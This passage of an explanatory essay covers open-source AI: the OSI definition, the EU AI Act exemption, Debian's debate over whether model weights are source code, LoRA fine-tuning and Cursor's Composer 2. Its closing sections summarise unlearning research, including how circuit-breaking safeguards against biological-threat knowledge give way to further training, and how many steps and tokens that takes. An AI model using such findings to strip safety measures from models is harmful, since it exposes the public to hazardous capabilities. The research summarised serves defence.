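Llama fails the definition, as The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reported the day the definition was released. In FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), Perens said that most AI companies have not accepted the OSI's authority, and he called Meta's statements the most glaring example. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, told FOSS Force that she had seen a Meta-sponsored report with its own definition of open source AI. Companies in Meta's position have good reason to want a looser definition, because the data information requirement covers all the training data, including what the developer can't share. A company facing copyright lawsuits would have to describe the material it might be sued over.

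Mark Dingemanse, one of the researchers behind the openness survey, argued for a graded approach in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. He repeated the survey's warning about corporate lobbying and added that a definition vague about datasets could be ineffective. He also thought BloomZ's Responsible AI licence should count towards openness, or at least not against it.

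The OSI replied in that thread that recognising degrees of openness helps openwashers. It cited Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s as an earlier attempt to benefit from the reputation of open source without granting all its freedoms. It argued that users either have control over the technology or they don't, and that all models that fall short should be classed together. It suggested that Dingemanse add a column to his table showing whether each system passes.

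That suggestion is good because a survey can score models in detail and also mark which ones pass. A law that exempts open-source models needs a threshold. But Kuhn's account of the drafting somewhat supports Dingemanse's worry, because it suggests the OSI set the threshold partly so that existing models could pass.

### Since version 1.0

The OSI planned to release new versions of the definition "as necessary", according to slides that the OSPO Alliance (2025) published in January. All Things Open's session *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) was described as including an update on recommendations to the OSI's board for a revised definition. Version 1.0 was still current two years after its release.

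The OSI's 2025 report described some progress, with the developers of Granite and DeepSeek R1 releasing more of their training code and more open datasets becoming available. But many people still used "open source AI" to mean open weights. Perens thought this was significant because the OSI had hoped its definition would reduce openwashing, but still reported it as a problem a year later. Brock's group now avoids the term "open source AI" where it can. She would rather define openness separately for software, data and weights, because each raises different legal questions.

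In August 2026 Mozilla published a framework in *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The next month the OSI summed up its own position in the title of *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). The OSI then began a series of small meetings about the definition's future, which it describes in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). Participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. The OSI scheduled meetings in Raleigh and Barcelona for October and reported in November that it had held the first.

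### The EU's exemption

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, give companies a legal reason to want the "open source" label. *Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, gives developers four main duties. They must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, including on how they trained and tested the model
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products
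- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, a category meant for the most capable ones.

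The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how it interprets these conditions. The guidelines aren't legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. They also add the condition that the developer must not make money from the model. This is stricter than the Open Source Definition, which lets people sell open-source software.

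| | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Architecture | Full code | Information only |
| Training code | Required | Not required |
| Training data | Data information, detailed enough to build an equivalent system | Public summary, also required of closed models |
| Charging for the model | Allowed | Not allowed, under the guidelines |

A developer who publishes weights under the MIT licence with adequate documentation could therefore qualify for the EU exemption without meeting the OSI's definition. Llama 2 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

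The exemption frees qualifying open-weight developers from documenting their training process for regulators, which closed developers must do. This is odd if the complaint about open weights is that nobody can see how the developer produced them. Both kinds of developer must still provide a training summary, but unlike the OSI's data information, it doesn't have to be detailed enough for someone to build an equivalent model.

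The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but apparently left the exemption unchanged, since a copy of *Article 53* from late August has the same wording. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* that developers whose models were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries.

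## Does being able to fine-tune a model make its weights source code?

Many defenders of open weights accept the preferred-form test and say weights pass it. People who want to change a large model usually start from its weights, and the defenders say developers do the same even when they have the training data. On this view, a developer who publishes weights under a free licence has published the source.

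### The case for weights as source

Aigars Mahinovs made this argument to Debian's developers in spring 2025, when they were debating how to apply the Debian Free Software Guidelines to AI models. The guidelines determine what may enter the main part of the distribution, and the OSI based its Open Source Definition on them. In the mailing-list thread *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Mahinovs described how a company adapts a general-purpose language model by training it further on the company's own data, which turns a "generic" binary into a "specialized" one. He therefore accepted that weights are like a binary, but thought that with models, the binary is what people prefer to modify. He found it hard to believe that anyone would rather edit gigabytes of text by hand.

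Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, took a similar position in early 2025. *Open source AI*, by the company's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, sets a minimum of weights under an open-source licence combined with open-source software. Wright calls this minimum a starting point and doesn't offer it as a formal definition. He says that most improvements people make to models don't involve the original training data. He also argues that the data is a poor fit for the preferred form because any one item has only a "tenuous and indirect connection" to the model's behaviour. This standard suits Red Hat, which sells a product that includes IBM's Granite models, but Wright is probably right about how people modify models.

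Other defenders add that training a similar model from scratch costs vastly more than fine-tuning and makes another model instead of modifying the existing one. They also point out that when someone publishes a program written by a chatbot, nobody expects them to publish the chatbot's training data, because the program's code is what people will edit, however it was written.

Critics reply that a company could spend $100,000 on computing time to compile a program, and the binary still wouldn't be source code. So a high cost doesn't by itself make something source code. But if compiling were that expensive and binaries were easy to edit, programmers might well prefer to edit binaries. Some critics take "preferred" to mean what people would choose if cost didn't matter, while defenders take it to mean what people choose at actual prices. The GPL doesn't specify which meaning applies, and the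 difference hardly mattered while compiling was cheap.

### How people change a model from its weights

A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which takes a lot of memory because the training code also has to keep running averages for every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

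W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, but training sets only the numbers in B and A. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of these numbers as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. Here that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 numbers in W.

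The saving comes from restricting the rank of the correction, BA. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so every row of BA is a multiple of A. At rank 8, each row of BA can be a mixture of eight rows, which seems to be enough for many purposes. In *LoRA*'s tests on four models, including GPT-3, the method did as well as full fine-tuning or better. For GPT-3, it could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

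People can publish B and A without W, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing supply of these ready-made adapters. Debian's guidelines allow patch files, which list changes to a program, and the Debian developer Sam Hartman compares adapters to them. The comparison fits how people share adapters, but people can't review an adapter by reading it, as they can a patch to source code.

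Companies with enough computing power can change a model much more. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described building its programming model Composer 2 from the published weights of Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued Kimi's pretraining, the broad early stage of training, on a new mix of data that was mostly code. It then gave the model coding tasks and updated all of its weights based on how good its solutions were.

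During this second phase, both the model's average performance and its best result over several attempts improved. Cursor takes this as evidence that the model was learning to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable on those it could already solve. The finished model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes a Cursor employee's estimate that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. So an outside company can transform a model without retraining it from the original data, though Cursor needed a great deal of its own data and computing power to do so.

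### Is fine-tuning like using a library?

Russ Allbery, another Debian developer, wasn't convinced by Mahinovs. Allbery compared fine-tuning to using a library (ready-made code that other programs call) without modifying it, which is all most people ever want to do with a library. He very rarely wants to modify libc, the standard library for C programs, but Debian still wouldn't ship it without source code, because people sometimes need to change it.

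Hartman thinks full fine-tuning is more like working in Smalltalk, a programming system whose users can alter a running program and save its entire memory as the new version. His comparison fits a model like Composer 2 better than Allbery's does, because Cursor updated all of Kimi's weights, while a program that calls libc leaves libc unchanged. Allbery's comparison fits low-rank adaptation better, since the original weights W stay fixed. Allbery is also right that uncommon changes matter, since even if 99% of people who modify a model start from the weights, the other 1% may need something else.

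Mahinovs gave another example, in which a programmer sets up an editor through its menus and the editor saves the settings as a binary memory dump. Allbery agreed that the dump would be the source, but only because a person had created it directly, whereas an automated process creates a model's weights. The GPL's test doesn't require that a person create the source directly, so this distinction needs a separate justification. Mahinovs also argued that a developer on a desert island would be better off with a model's weights than without them. Allbery answered that the same is true of any useful proprietary program.

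In May, Allbery argued that source code should pass the preferred-form test, but that people should also be able to audit it and see how the software was constructed. Weights are enough for some modifications but don't reveal, for example, how the developers labelled their data. He shares the worry about hidden advertising that Mo Zhou had raised against the OSI's definition, and thinks people with the training data could at least rebuild smaller models without the advertising. He would require the data even if the developer had not kept it.

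The audit requirement is a much stronger objection than the library comparison, because showing that a model can be fine-tuned doesn't address it. But it goes beyond the GPL's wording, and someone who thinks source only has to be easy to modify can reject it. Allbery also distrusted his own temptation to exclude training data from the definition of source, because doing so would be very convenient for Debian, which probably couldn't handle the data like source code. He preferred to admit the problem and decide what to do about it.

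Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer science professor at Télécom Paris, takes a middle position in the same thread. He agrees that most changes to big models will start from the weights, but says the most general way of changing a model requires the full training dataset and pipeline. He also suggests that models may be the first works to have several "source codes", with different users preferring different ones for different changes.

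The best starting point for modifying a model seems to depend on the change. With an ordinary program, people use the same source code to correct a typo and to redesign half the program. With a model, the weights are the obvious starting point for changing the tone of its answers, but someone who wants a version that never learned from a particular book needs the training data. The GPL defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", as if there were only one such form. Zacchiroli thought Debian should debate how much to require while accepting that it's better to have the data than not.

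### When the developer keeps something better

Under Hartman's *Proposal Alternative* (2025), what a developer must release depends on how the developer modifies the model. A developer could satisfy Debian by providing the original training data, or a base model and the data used to fine-tune it. In some cases a model and the tools for fine-tuning it would be enough, if the developer also modifies it that way. But no form would count as preferred if the developer had "a more preferred form of modification that is not public".

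The rule has mixed results for a lab that has published a model's weights and is working on its next model. The lab would probably fix a small fault in the published model by fine-tuning the same weights that everyone else has, but it would often build a new generation by revising its data and training code and training from scratch. If the new model counts as the next version of the old one, the lab is keeping private a form it prefers to the weights, so the weights fail Hartman's test, though they may pass if the new model counts as a separate work.

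Mahinovs would presumably call a new version trained from scratch a separate work, because he distinguishes modifying a model from recreating one or developing a new one. The comparison with ordinary software suggests that it is a modified version of the same work. The second version of a program usually starts as a copy of the first version's source code, and a lab that trains from scratch carries over its data and code, not its weights. Not every new model is made this way, though, since developers also make new versions by training existing weights further.

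Cursor has done both. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the company built Composer 2.5 by going back to Kimi K2.5's weights and following much the same recipe as before. Under Hartman's rule, Cursor would have to publish the data it added, which it hasn't done, but not Moonshot's original data. Moonshot would have to publish that original data if it uses it to build Kimi's successors. The same weights could then count as source for Cursor but not for Moonshot. Cursor has since begun training a model from scratch, with ten to twenty times the computing power used for its earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. The company may have wanted to stop depending on someone else's model, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning had reached its limit.

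Debian never voted on Hartman's rule or on Zhou's stricter one, which Hartman's was meant to replace. Zhou's would have kept a model out of Debian's main section if its developer withheld the original training data or program. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that discussion opened on 21 April and that eight developers seconded Zhou's proposal. Zhou acknowledged that almost no useful existing model would qualify. Someone replying to Hartman worried that an overly strict rule would exclude even small models for checking spelling and grammar.

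Zhou soon withdrew the proposal because the community was "underprepared" to vote. Allbery (2025), in *withdrawing Proposal A*, agreed and admitted that he hadn't thought the question through as thoroughly as he had believed. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, withdrew his alternative on 8 May, though it had too few seconders to go to a vote anyway. Debian voted in August 2026 on a different question, whether contributors may use generative AI in their work.

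Debian had been distributing weights without their training data for over twenty years. Pappacoda (2025), in *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*, gives the example of gnubg, a backgammon program that has been in Debian since 2001 and includes a neural network. Allbery, who used to maintain the package, said he hadn't given the weights much thought. Pappacoda says large language models are currently too big for Debian to retrain, but smaller models may not be. One project trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 20 minutes. Storage could still be a problem, since GPT-2's original dataset was 40 GB and Debian's largest package is 1 GB.

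### What fine-tuning struggles to remove

A company that wants a model with no knowledge of its competitors could fine-tune an open-weight model to stop mentioning them, or delete every reference to them from the training data and retrain. Experiments on other subjects suggest that the two methods would produce quite different models, even if both gave the same answers at first.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches, using biology knowledge as a stand-in for information about biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them they filtered the data first. The stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. They trained another model on unfiltered data and then added safeguards,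 including circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

Both approaches greatly reduced the models' scores on questions about the subject, and filtering had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities. The two approaches gave different results when the researchers trained the models further or put the missing information in the prompt.

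| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Knowledge stayed low | Knowledge quickly returned |
| Further training on the removed subject | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model could use it | Model struggled to use it |
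| Training on the subject and answer supplied | Defence failed | Defence failed |

This is good evidence for Zacchiroli's claim that some changes require the data. Someone with the dataset can train a model that never learned a subject, whereas changing only the weights may just suppress what the model learned. The filtered models could still learn the subject later. The attacks on them used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training, and someone with resources like Cursor's could presumably teach them much more. O'Brien and colleagues tested fairly small models on factual questions, so the gap may be different for larger models or other kinds of behaviour.

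Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, help explain why matching a retrained model's answers isn't enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both English and Korean text. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights had evidently kept something that no longer showed in its outputs.

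Researchers have since made some progress on this. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and that further training easily reverses those changes. Their own method targets the minor components and resisted this reversal substantially better on three datasets. But *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that removed knowledge can return even when no one tries to restore it, simply because the weights are stored at lower precision, a common way to save memory. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that current evaluations can't establish that information will stay removed through later updates.

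Lee and colleagues did find a way to get close to the results of retraining. They suppressed the unwanted ability, partly scrambled the model's weights with random noise, then trained the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. On their language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning the ability as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, but it also used unlabelled text from that data, which an outsider would have to replace. It took 60–80% of the computing power of retraining, so starting from the weights loses most of its advantage in computing power for a change this thorough.
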